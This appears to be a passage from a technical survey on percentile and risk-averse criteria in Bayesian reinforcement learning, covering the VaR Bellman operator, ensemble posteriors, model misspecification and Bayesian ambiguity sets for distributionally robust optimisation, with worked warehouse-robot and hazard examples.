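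After ten trips, the 5% quantile of the short route's return is 1.45. The long route has a certain return of 2.13, so the warehouse robot takes it when $\delta=0.05$. The robot takes the short route only when $\delta$ exceeds about 0.26.

The problem's difficulty depends on what the agent doesn't know. If only the rewards are uncertain and the uncertainty is Gaussian, the problem can be solved efficiently. With general uncertainty about the transitions, it is NP-hard. For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor approximate the return with a second-order expansion. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the resulting policy's error as order $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$, where $\delta$ is the percentile level and $N^*$ grows with the amount of data. For the same error bound, the 1st percentile therefore needs five times as much data as the 5th.

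### Why the percentile has no ordinary Bellman equation

Ordinary planning works backwards, computing the value of each state by averaging the values of the next states. Percentiles cannot be combined this way. Suppose the robot goes to one of two unfamiliar aisles, each with probability one half. Deliveries succeed with unknown probability $X$ in the first aisle and $Y$ in the second, and their posteriors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The 5% quantile is 0.05 in each aisle, so working backwards gives 0.05 at the start. But the overall success probability is $(X+Y)/2$, and its 5% quantile is 0.158, because $X$ and $Y$ are rarely both low.

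Working backwards can also give a result that is too optimistic. Suppose each aisle has a 4% chance of being permanently blocked, and every delivery succeeds if its aisle is open. The 5% quantile is then 1 in each aisle, so working backwards gives 1 at the start as well. But the chance that at least one aisle is blocked is 7.8%, so the correct 5% quantile at the start is 0.5.

Benyamine and colleagues studied risk measures, which are rules for turning a random return into a single number. They considered those that depend only on the return's distribution and never fall when the return rises under every model. They proved that if the true model is unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case satisfy the Bellman equations for all the problems they consider. A compatible risk measure must give the sum of independent returns a value equal to the sum of their separate values, and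 the quantile fails to do this in the two-aisle example. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, also fails this requirement.

Even the posterior average of the return does not satisfy the Bellman equation. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 per step in a state called Start and stays there after each step with an unknown probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, its average return is $2\log 2\approx1.386$, but putting this number into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives 1.347. If the agent is still in Start after several steps, $X$ is probably high, and a value function that depends only on the current state cannot account for this.

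For the same reason, the best policy for the percentile may need memory. If a new model were drawn at every step, the past would carry no information about the current model, and the average would satisfy a Bellman equation, with a value of 1.333, but the percentile still would not.

### The value-at-risk Bellman operator

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives up on the exact percentile and computes a lower bound by taking a quantile at every step:

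$$(\mathcal{T}_\alpha v)(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^{\top}(r_{s,a}+\gamma v)\big].$$

For each action, the operator takes the $\alpha$-quantile of the one-step return across the models in the posterior. It then picks the action with the highest quantile.

Repeated application converges because two properties of quantiles make the operator a contraction. If every next-state value rises by $c$, every possible one-step return rises by exactly $\gamma c$, and so does the quantile. If some next-state values rise and none fall, the quantile cannot fall. If two value functions $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $c$ in every state, then $u$ lies between $v-c$ and $v+c$, so $\mathcal{T}_\alpha u$ lies between $\mathcal{T}_\alpha v-\gamma c$ and $\mathcal{T}_\alpha v+\gamma c$. Each application therefore shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$,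 and there is exactly one fixed point $\hat v$.

Setting $\alpha=\delta/S$, where $S$ is the number of states, makes $\hat v$ a safe estimate. The proof is the same as for RSVF, except that it divides the permitted error among the $S$ states instead of all state-action pairs, because a given policy takes only one action in each state. In the blocked-aisles example, splitting the 5% between the two aisles leaves 2.5% for each, so the quantile in each drops from 1 to 0. The estimate at the start is then 0, which is safe but well below the correct 0.5.

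The union bound makes the estimate only slightly more conservative here. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the independence of the posteriors in different states to raise the level from $\delta/S$ to $1-(1-\delta)^{1/S}$. For 20 states and $\delta=0.05$, that changes 0.00250 to 0.00256. As with RSVF, the estimate is conservative mainly because every state's quantile has to be low enough at once.

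*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* also bounds the loss. With 20 states, $\delta=0.05$ and plenty of data, the gap between the best percentile and the operator's estimate is at most about $5.6/(1-\gamma)$ posterior standard deviations of the most uncertain one-step return, or about 56 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The bound is loose, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of observations $N$ grows.

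The calculation uses no ambiguity set, but the operator is equivalent to a robust one. In each state, it minimises the one-step return over all transition vectors for which that return is at least the quantile. These vectors form a half-space that moves whenever $v$ changes. Iterating the operator always converges because it is a contraction, whereas RSVF's loop may never stop.

The algorithm estimates each quantile from posterior samples, as RSVF does. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the posterior density at the quantile, and that density is low in the tail. With 100 states and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ is 0.0005, so on average only one draw in 2,000 falls below the quantile.

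### How it performed

The experiments used RiverSwim, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, and a pest-control problem with 50 states and 5 actions. The pest-control problem had two versions with different numbers of posterior samples. The researchers built a posterior from logged data with Dirichlet priors, trained policies on some of the sampled models, and measured the 5% quantile of each policy's return on other sampled models.

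| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population-Small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 | 458.0 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region ($L_1$ ball) | 67.3 | 369.7 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region (weighted $L_1$ ball) | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-Robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The advantage over credible regions was large in the pest-control problem and negligible in RiverSwim, where the VaR result had a margin of error of about 5. Soft-Robust, which gives more weight to the average return and offers no percentile guarantee, was slightly better on the inventory problem. It also did better in RiverSwim and Population when the target was the 30% quantile.

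The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the results show that the VaR operator is good at raising a posterior percentile. They leave open how often the true return falls below that percentile, which someone relying on the 95% figure would want to know.

### Bayesian risk MDPs and learning while acting

The percentile criterion applies a risk measure once, to the return under a fixed model, which is called static risk. The VaR operator applies one at every step, as though a new model were drawn from the posterior each time, which is called nested risk. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) developed the nested approach for problems with a fixed number of steps and accounted for the data that would arrive along the way. Benyamine and colleagues regard nesting as one way to recover Bellman equations. However, the resulting number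 is harder to interpret, because a nested 5% quantile is not the 5% quantile of any quantity the system's operator will observe.

Two recent papers work out how far the nested value lies from the truth. Write $\sigma_s$ for the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true transitions, and $n_s$ for the number of observed transitions from state $s$ under the policy. For large samples, Song and colleagues show that using the $\alpha$-quantile shifts the one-step estimate by an average of

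$$z_\alpha\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{n_s}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. In the robot's simplified problem, where only a delivery has value, $\sigma_s=0.5$ and $n_s=10$. The formula gives a shift of −0.26 at the 5% level, and hence an estimate of 0.24, close to the exact posterior quantile of 0.245. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the corresponding result for CVaR. Averaging over the worst 5% moves the estimate down by 2.06 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for the quantile.

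For an agent that is still learning, the sign of $z_\alpha$ determines whether the shift discourages or encourages unfamiliar actions. The shift is a penalty on those actions when the percentile is below the median and a bonus when it is above.

Song and colleagues let the quantile level rise over time. At the $k$-th update, their algorithm uses

$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\Big\{1-\kappa\,r_k(s,a)\,\frac{\ln 2k}{\sqrt k},\ \underline\alpha\Big\},$$

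where $r_k(s,a)$ is the pair's visit count relative to the average, $\kappa$ sets the sensitivity, and $\underline\alpha$ is the lowest level allowed. With $\kappa=1$ and a floor of 0.2, a pair with an average number of visits has a level of 0.2 at the tenth update, 0.47 at the hundredth and 0.76 at the thousandth. Less-visited pairs get higher levels.

They compared this schedule with fixed quantiles and with posterior sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In a six-state RiverSwim, an agent with a fixed 10% quantile stayed near the starting bank and collected almost no reward. With ten states, even fixed 30% and 50% quantiles kept the agent there. A pessimistic agent avoids what it has little data on, so it never gathers the data that would change its estimate. The adaptive agent reached the large reward sooner than posterior sampling did.

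The other test was a slippery grid with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. Once in the hole, the agent had only a 20% chance per step of getting out. The quantile methods all lost less reward than posterior sampling, which sometimes drew a model that made the shortcut look attractive. The 30% quantile generally did better than the median, but the even more cautious 10% quantile could do worse than the 30% one.

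The adaptive schedule eventually becomes optimistic, which limits its use for safety. Song and colleagues distinguish their problem from safe exploration, and nothing in their method limits how bad a mistake can be. Their theoretical guarantee bounds Bayesian regret, the reward lost through learning, averaged over environments drawn from the prior. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of interactions. Like average coverage, it provides little assurance about any one unusual environment.

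Wang and Zhou's agent explores differently. It draws a small number of models from the posterior and estimates CVaR from them, so chance variation in the draws leads it to try different actions. In their analysis of bandits (problems in which actions do not affect future states), they use about $1/q$ samples to estimate the average over the worst share $q$. For $q=5\%$, the estimate is the worst of 20 draws.

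### Ensembles in place of a posterior

Taking the worst of a few models is also how many offline methods handle tasks that are too large for a Dirichlet posterior, such as controlling a simulated robot with continuous joint angles. They train several neural networks to predict the next state from the same log, and treat this ensemble as a sample from the posterior. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, describe the common objective:

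$$\max_\pi\ \big[\text{the } k\text{-th lowest of } R(\pi,P_1),\dots,R(\pi,P_N)\big].$$

With $N$ members, the $k$-th lowest return is the $k/N$ quantile of the ensemble. Choosing $k=1$ gives a robust MDP whose ambiguity set consists of the $N$ networks. In an ensemble of 20, the lowest return is the 5% quantile and the second lowest is the 10% quantile, with no quantiles available in between.

Suppose the 20 members really were independent draws from a correct posterior. For a policy chosen without looking at them, the true model is one more draw, equally likely to take any rank among the 21, so the true return falls below the worst member's with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. A single ensemble may still be misleading, because there is a 36% chance that all 20 members' returns lie above the posterior's 5% quantile. It takes 59 members to bring that chance below 5%. Optimising the policy against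 the same members makes matters worse, because the policy can exploit errors that happen to look harmless in all of them.

Lin, Wang and Zheng's own method, PhyB, averages the predictions of several ensemble members instead of relying on one. At each state and action, it uses the $k$ networks that predict the lowest next value and gives more weight to the lower predictions. Raising $k$ makes the method less pessimistic, while enlarging the ensemble makes it more pessimistic on average. Their lower-bound theorem allows for a small error from the weighting and requires the true dynamics to be in the ensemble. They consider this condition easy to meet with good data and a large pool of networks.

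A finite set of neural networks seems unlikely to contain the exact dynamics of a robot. The theorem includes an error term for this case, but the term is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. If the ensemble always misses the true dynamics by a total variation distance of 0.001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound allows an overestimate of about 1,960 times the maximum reward per step. No policy can have a discounted return above 100 times that reward, so the bound is vacuous at these values.

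Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "posterior" in a different sense in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*. They start with equal weights on all ensemble members, then raise the weights of those whose predictions agree with the agent's current value estimates. They argue that pessimism prevents agents from generalising beyond the log, and they report better benchmark results without it. But their scheme gives a network more weight for matching the agent's value estimates, whether or not it predicts the recorded next states well. A 5% quantile based on these weights would therefore not show which models the data support.

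### What the percentile takes from the prior

*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* stresses that its algorithms work with any posterior, however it was computed, so errors in the posterior carry over to the guarantee. Wang and Zhou assume that the true environment belongs to their parametric family. The large-sample results in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* assume that the logged data cover every state and action infinitely often in the limit, and that the prior no longer matters. Song and colleagues note that a fixed Dirichlet prior adds only a constant number of imaginary observations, which the data eventually outweigh.

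The data can take a long time to outweigh the prior. A flat Dirichlet prior adds one imaginary transition to each possible next state, so in a problem with 50 states it adds 50 to every state-action pair. After ten real transitions from a pair, the prior still accounts for five sixths of the weight in the posterior mean.

The tails of a posterior are more sensitive to the prior than its mean is, especially when the bad outcome has never occurred. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and a Dirichlet posterior of $(10,10,1)$. At the 20% level, a credible region guarantees an expected reward of only 0.025. The paper puts the direct quantile at 0.17, though an exact calculation gives 0.15. With a flat prior, this posterior corresponds to 18 trials, nine for each good outcome and none for the bad one.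 What it implies about how often the bad outcome might happen therefore depends on the prior's single imaginary observation of that outcome.

Changing that number while keeping the log fixed gives the following results at the 5% level:

| Imaginary observations per outcome | 95% upper limit on the bad outcome's probability | Guaranteed expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.13 |
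| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |

All three priors treat the outcomes symmetrically, and an engineer might describe any of them as uninformative. With a classical confidence limit, which uses no prior, the upper bound on the bad outcome's probability would be 0.153 and the guaranteed reward 0.06. If the true probability is 5%, the expected reward is 0.19, and 18 trials contain no bad outcome 40% of the time. In those cases, the guaranteed reward under the third prior is 0.25 at 95% confidence, above the true expected reward of 0.19.

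## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong

Enough logged data can overcome a poor prior, provided the prior gives some probability to models near the truth, but it cannot correct for a model class that excludes the truth. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the models in the class, so the posterior concentrates on one of them, however badly it describes the environment, and the credible region shrinks around it. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, therefore considers a wrong class more troublesome than a wrong prior in models with a fixed number of parameters.

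### The closest model in the class

The posterior favours the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth. If the data have distribution $q$ and a model gives each outcome $x$ the probability $f(x)$, the divergence is

$$D(q\,\|\,f)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{f(x)} .$$

The divergence between $q$ and $f$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $q$ and $f$ can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an event whose true probability is positive.

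The reason this particular measure matters lies in how Bayes' rule compares two models. After $n$ independent records, the posterior odds of $f$ against $g$ are the prior odds times the product of the ratios $f(x_i)/g(x_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers that sum grows roughly like

$$n\,\big[D(q\,\|\,g)-D(q\,\|\,f)\big].$$

The odds in favour of the closer model grow exponentially with $n$, while the prior odds stay constant.

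Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of models, which may contain more than one, and need not converge to a fixed distribution over that set. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example. An agent believes that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, but the coin is fair, so both models are equally wrong. Each extra head over the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, so a surplus of 50 heads in 10,000 tosses produces odds of $2^{100}$ to one. A fair coin gives a surplus at least that large, of either heads or tails, more than half the time. The agent is then almost certain of one model even though the other is no worse, and further tosses can make it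 equally certain of the other.

Later work established when the posterior does concentrate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that it concentrates near the KL-closest model if the prior puts enough probability near that model and the class is not too complex. Their result holds even when the unknown is a whole function. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself. The requirements are mild for small parametric families. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove concentration when the parameters lie in a closed, bounded, convex set, the prior density is bounded above and away from zero, and the likelihood is well behaved.

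### More data can certify a harmful action

Suppose an action causes harm with probability 0.02 in context A and 0.20 in context B, and 90% of the records come from A. The agent assumes one shared rate of harm, $\theta$, with a flat prior. It is allowed to use the action once its 95% upper bound on $\theta$ falls below 0.05.

The KL-closest shared rate minimises

$$0.9\,D(0.02\,\|\,\theta)+0.1\,D(0.20\,\|\,\theta),$$

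where each $D$ compares two harm probabilities. The minimum is at the weighted average, $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.20=0.038$. Context B counts for only a tenth of the total because it supplies only a tenth of the records, and the severity of what happens there plays no role.

With 4 harms in 100 records, the upper bound is about 9% and the agent does not use the action. This bound is already far below the true rate in B, but the agent's uncertainty keeps it above the 5% limit. The bound first drops below the limit at about 930 records, and from then on the agent may take an action in B that causes harm at four times the allowed rate. With 380 harms in 10,000 records, the bound is about 4.1% and the agent uses the action.

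A wrong prior has a different effect. Suppose all the records come from B, so a single rate of 0.20 is correct, but an engineer starts the agent with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which is equivalent to 100 imaginary records with one harm.

| Records | 95% upper bound: wrong prior, right class (only B) | 95% upper bound: flat prior, wrong class (A and B mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
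| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.041 |

These figures assume that harms occur in exactly their expected proportions, rounded to whole numbers. The wrong prior is a problem mainly when the log is short. With it, the bound is below the true rate at 100 records but no longer below it at 1,000. With the wrong class, the problem gets worse as the log grows. A prior that gives zero probability to every rate above 0.05 would count as a wrong class, because no amount of data could give those rates positive probability.

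The estimated harm rate of 0.038 is correct if future uses come from contexts A and B in the same proportions as in the log. It fails if the proportions change, or if the limit is meant to protect the people in context B as well as the average person.

A set that needs no prior has the same problem. The Hoeffding set around the pooled frequency would certify the same action after about 15,000 records. Like the credible region, it relies on the Markov assumption, which fails when the context affects the outcome but is missing from the state.

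Acting on the estimate also changes the data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents that choose actions, observe the consequences and update a model that may be wrong. The agents' actions sometimes never settle, because the best-fitting model depends on what the agent does. In the hazard example, suppose that after 10,000 records the agent starts using the action equally often in both contexts. Harms then occur in 11% of uses. It still takes about 1,400 more uses and 150 harms, nearly all in B, to push the upper bound back above 5%, because the estimate also includes the 10,000 records that were used to certify the action.

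### The right centre with the wrong width

In some problems the KL-closest model gives the right value for the quantity of interest. For instance, an ordinary average estimates a mean correctly even if the noise model is wrong. The credible region can still fail because its width comes from the assumed noise.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) compares the width of the posterior with the spread of the maximum likelihood estimate across repeated datasets. In large samples the posterior is approximately normal and centred near that estimate, even when the model is wrong. The posterior's variance depends on how sharply the assumed likelihood curves around its peak, while the estimate's variance also depends on how much the data actually vary. The two variances agree when the model is right and generally differ when it is wrong.

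Their example is a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The model assumes a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is $\sigma$. The credible interval extends $z/\sqrt n$ on either side of the average of $n$ observations, where $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval, but it should extend $z\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the error of a robot's position sensor has three times the assumed standard deviation, the 95% interval covers the true position only 49% of the time. If it has half the assumed standard deviation, coverage exceeds 99.9%. Neither figure depends on $n$, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

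The direction of the error is hard to anticipate in a complicated model. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that credible sets can be either overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level even when the model identifies the quantity of interest correctly. In the hazard example, the credible set has about the right width for the pooled rate, but its coverage of the rate in B falls to zero because it is centred on the wrong value.

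### A posterior that favours bad models

Grünwald and van Ommen found a worse case, in which the class contains a good model and the prior gives it substantial weight, but the posterior moves away from it. In the published version (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), each record starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, an input $X$ is drawn uniformly from $-1$ to 1 and the output $Y$ is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The agent fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere.

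The true curve, the horizontal line $Y=0$, is in the model class. Combined with the average noise variance, it is also the KL-closest model. The only false assumption is that the noise variance is constant. Yet with 100 records, about half of them at the origin, the posterior favours wiggly, high-degree curves. The records at the origin cause this, even though they lie exactly on the true curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian inference performed very well.

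This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over many models. Suppose the models in the average have low noise and slightly different coefficients. Their predictions agree at the origin and spread out away from it, so the average predicts little variation at the origin and more elsewhere. That matches the data better than any model with constant noise can. The average therefore assigns high probability to the observed outcomes, even though the individual curves in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can occur only when the model class is not convex, meaning that some averages of its distributions lie outside it. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) describes simulations in which the posterior of a non-convex class approached the best such average instead of the best single model.

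The longer 2014 version tested the effect with 50 candidate variables, four of which mattered. With fewer than about 100 records, the squared prediction error was around three times that of the best model in the class. The posterior also underestimated its prediction error. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise assumption was correct, adding variables did no harm.

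These experiments used finite samples and finite classes, so they do not prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever with infinitely many variables. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that for a more artificial classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose harsh conditions on purpose, and the effect was smaller when the easy records also had a little noise. Not every wrong noise model causes this problem. In the regression problems that Kleijn and van der Vaart analysed, assuming Gaussian errors still led to the correct function when the errors were not Gaussian.

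The danger for a robust planner is an ambiguity set that is both badly centred and too small. Grünwald and van Ommen repair the posterior by giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule, which is one of several ways to repair it.

### How far the robust value can exceed the true value

The damage to a robust plan depends on how far the true transitions lie outside its ambiguity sets. Let $p^\star$ be the true transition vector for a state and the action the policy takes there. Suppose every ambiguity set contains some vector $q$ within $L_1$ distance $\eta$ of the corresponding $p^\star$. Let $v$ be the robust value function, and let $\mathrm{span}(v)$ be the difference between its highest and lowest values.

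Changing $p^\star$ into $q$ moves at most $\eta/2$ of probability from some next states to others, and each unit moved changes the average next value by at most $\mathrm{span}(v)$. Therefore

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}p^\top v\ \le\ q^\top v\ \le\ (p^\star)^\top v+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{span}(v).$$

When $\eta=0$, this is the condition the safe-update lemma requires. When $\eta>0$, a single robust update can exceed the true update by up to $\gamma\,\eta\,\mathrm{span}(v)/2$.

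These one-step errors accumulate. Let $M$ be the largest amount by which the robust value exceeds the policy's true value in any state. Adding the one-step error to the argument that proved the lemma gives

$$M\le\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\mathrm{span}(v)}{2}+\gamma M,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad M\le\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,\mathrm{span}(v)}{2(1-\gamma)} .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $\eta=0.1$ and a span of 10, the robust value can be too high by as much as 4.5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can return more than 10, so the error could be nearly half of the maximum return. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a span of 100, the bound is 495, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 100.

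The inequality cannot be improved in general, because it becomes an equality if each ambiguity set contains a single model and, in every state, the true model has $\eta/2$ more probability on the worst next state and $\eta/2$ less on the best. In many problems the loss is smaller. The warehouse robot's values have a span of only 1, so the bound for $\eta=0.1$ is 0.45. Moving 0.05 of probability from Delivered to Jammed on the short route lowers its return by less than this, 0.28, because only the steps that start at Base are uncertain.

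A planner needs a value for $\eta$ to use the bound, but cannot calculate one from the posterior alone. In a uniform version of the hazard example, the action causes harm with probability 0.038 in every context. If contexts arrive independently in the stated proportions, the harm counts have the same distribution in both environments, and so do the posteriors. After 10,000 records, the credible region extends to a harm probability of about 0.041. In the uniform environment, the region usually contains the true distribution, in which case $\eta$ is zero. In the hazard example, the true distribution for context B lies at an $L_1$ distance of about 0.32 from the region.

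In practice, $\eta$ has to come from elsewhere. *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (2023) avoids the issue by assuming that the true model lies inside the ambiguity set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) assumes a known limit on the error for each state and action, and suggests taking it from statistical confidence intervals or domain knowledge. Confidence intervals that pool the two contexts would miss the error in B, so the limit would have to come from domain knowledge.

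### What a larger radius costs

If an engineer knows an upper limit on $\eta$, adding it to every radius puts the true model back inside the sets and restores the guarantee, but it also lowers the robust value. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a robust update equals an ordinary update on the central model minus a penalty that depends on the policy and the value function. For an $L_1$ ball of radius $\psi$, the penalty is $\gamma\,\psi\,\mathrm{span}(v)/2$, as long as the best next state has probability at least $\psi/2$ under the central model. The extra radius can therefore lower the estimate by as much as the error it guards against, which is 4.5 in the numerical example.

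More data will not reduce this loss of return, because the margin accounts for an error that data do not remove. Even if the warehouse robot had an unlimited log and the exact probabilities for the short route, a permanent margin above about 0.23 would keep it on the long route and reduce its return by 0.6.

Shapiro and colleagues show that a KL ball with a small radius $\varepsilon$ raises the worst-case expected cost by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the cost. Because of the square root, even a tiny radius has a noticeable effect. For a ball centered on the shared harm rate of 0.038, a radius of 0.002 raises the worst case to about 0.05, which is enough to block the action.

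The set needs a KL radius of about 0.185, or an $L_1$ radius of 0.324, to cover the true rate in B. It then protects people in B, but it also blocks the action in A, where the harm rate is only 2% and 90% of the uses occur. After the same 10,000 records, an agent that keeps a separate rate for each context has upper bounds of 0.023 in A and 0.22 in B, so it uses the action in A and avoids it in B. It could certify the action in A after only about 170 records in total, much sooner than the pooled model. When there are many contexts, each separate rate is estimated from fewer records, but this matters less as data accumulate.

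### What model checks can detect

An analyst would only split the records by context if they suspected that context matters. A posterior predictive check can provide evidence for that suspicion. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new datasets with them, and compares some feature of those datasets with the same feature of the real log. A large discrepancy means the model does not reproduce that feature.

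In the hazard example, the number of harms in B is a good feature to check. By 930 records, when the pooled bound first drops below 5%, the log contains about 93 records from B with about 19 harms. A shared rate of 0.038 predicts only three or four. The check would therefore expose the problem before the agent certified the action. It works less well with little data. At 100 records, there might be two harms among ten records from B, and the pooled posterior gives a 9% probability of at least that many.

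The total number of harms would not reveal the misspecification, because the posterior fits that number almost perfectly. If nobody recorded the context and contexts arrive independently, no other feature of the harm record can reveal it either, because the harms behave like independent events with a single rate. But if context B comes in long stretches, such as night shifts, the harms will cluster, and a check for clustering can reveal a hidden cause. A check also has no data on a context that never appears in the log.

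Good overall predictions are weak evidence of a good posterior. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the averaged prediction gives the observed outcomes high probability because hypercompression improves that score. Standard model selection methods, including several forms of cross-validation, also had serious problems in this example. The fault is visible in the squared error, so a check should use the quantity the decision depends on.

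The procedure for reducing the weight of the data is also a loose check on the model. It lowers the weight a lot only when the posterior has failed to concentrate, and a Bayesian who trusted the model would not expect that failure. The hazard example would pass this check because its posterior concentrates quickly and smoothly on 0.038.

Another approach is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with slightly different models and checking whether the conclusion changes. According to Jewson, analysts often just try the alternatives that come to mind, and formal versions that vary the likelihood systematically are rare. Parameters in different models may not mean the same thing, so comparing the models' predictions can be more useful. Agreement is reassuring only if the models differ in the assumption that might be wrong. For example, ten models that all pool the harm rate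 but use different priors would all end up near 0.038.

A theoretical result limits what any of this can establish. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, report that for any parametric Bayesian model there is another, as close to it as desired in total variation distance (half the $L_1$ distance), that leads to the opposite conclusion about a quantity of interest, however large the dataset. This other model need not be plausible, but to dismiss it an engineer needs a reason from outside the data, such as a physical limit on how the robot can move.

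## Ambiguity sets built from a posterior that tolerates a wrong model

A planner who distrusts the model class can put an extra margin around the ordinary posterior, or compute a different posterior that is less distorted by bad data or a bad model and use a smaller margin. Researchers have studied both ideas mostly for single decisions, in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The agent picks a decision $x$, an outcome $\xi$ occurs, and the agent incurs a loss $f(x,\xi)$. DRO selects the decision that minimises the worst-case expected loss over an ambiguity set of distributions, which makes it a one-step robust MDP with losses in place of rewards.

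### A margin around the ordinary posterior

Shapiro and colleagues call their version Bayesian DRO. It surrounds each model $P_\theta$ with a ball of distributions $Q$ whose KL divergence from the model is at most $\varepsilon$, finds the highest expected cost in each ball, and averages the results over the posterior $\Pi$:

$$\min_x\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\Big[\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P_\theta)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(x,\xi)]\Big].$$

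The balls protect against a true distribution that is close to the models without being one of them, but not against picking the wrong model, because the objective averages over the uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose the posterior gives 90% to a model under which a decision has an expected cost of 1, and 10% to a model under which its expected cost is 100. With a tiny radius, Bayesian DRO values the decision at about 10.9, far below its expected cost under the second model.

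Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, wanted a true worst case and proposed two Bayesian ambiguity sets, an approach they call DRO-BAS. The predictive set contains every distribution close to the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of all the models weighted by posterior probability:

$$D\big(Q\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}[P_\theta]\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

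The expectation set contains every distribution that is close to the models on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\big[D(Q\|P_\theta)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The predictive set protects against errors in the agent's overall forecast of the next outcome. The expectation set protects against distributions that match the plausible models reasonably well on average, and for the same $\varepsilon$ it is never larger than the predictive set. It is also easier to use, because it keeps the worst-case cost finite when a normal model has an unknown mean and variance and the cost is proportional to the outcome. The predictive distribution of that model is a Student's t, whose tails are so heavy that the worst case is infinite over any KL ball around it.

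How large does the radius have to be? Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, answer this for the expectation set and several standard models. The set contains the true distribution $P^\star$ when

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ D(P^\star\|P_{\bar\theta})+G,$$

where $\bar\theta$ is a single parameter that summarises the posterior and $G$ measures how spread out the posterior is. For a normal model with known variance and a flat prior, $\bar\theta$ is the sample average and $G=1/(2n)$. More data shrink $G$ to zero, but they cannot remove the divergence between the truth and the best model.

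Suppose daily demand at a shop is normal with mean 25 and standard deviation 5, but a fifth of the sales records are errors centred on 75. The posterior concentrates near a mean of 35, and the ambiguity set needs a radius of about 2 to include the true demand distribution. A set that large also includes a normal distribution with mean 45, so the shopkeeper has to prepare for sales far above what the shop will see.

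KL balls also cannot account for outcomes that have zero probability under every model. If every model of the short route gives a jam zero probability, so does every distribution in the ball, however large its radius.

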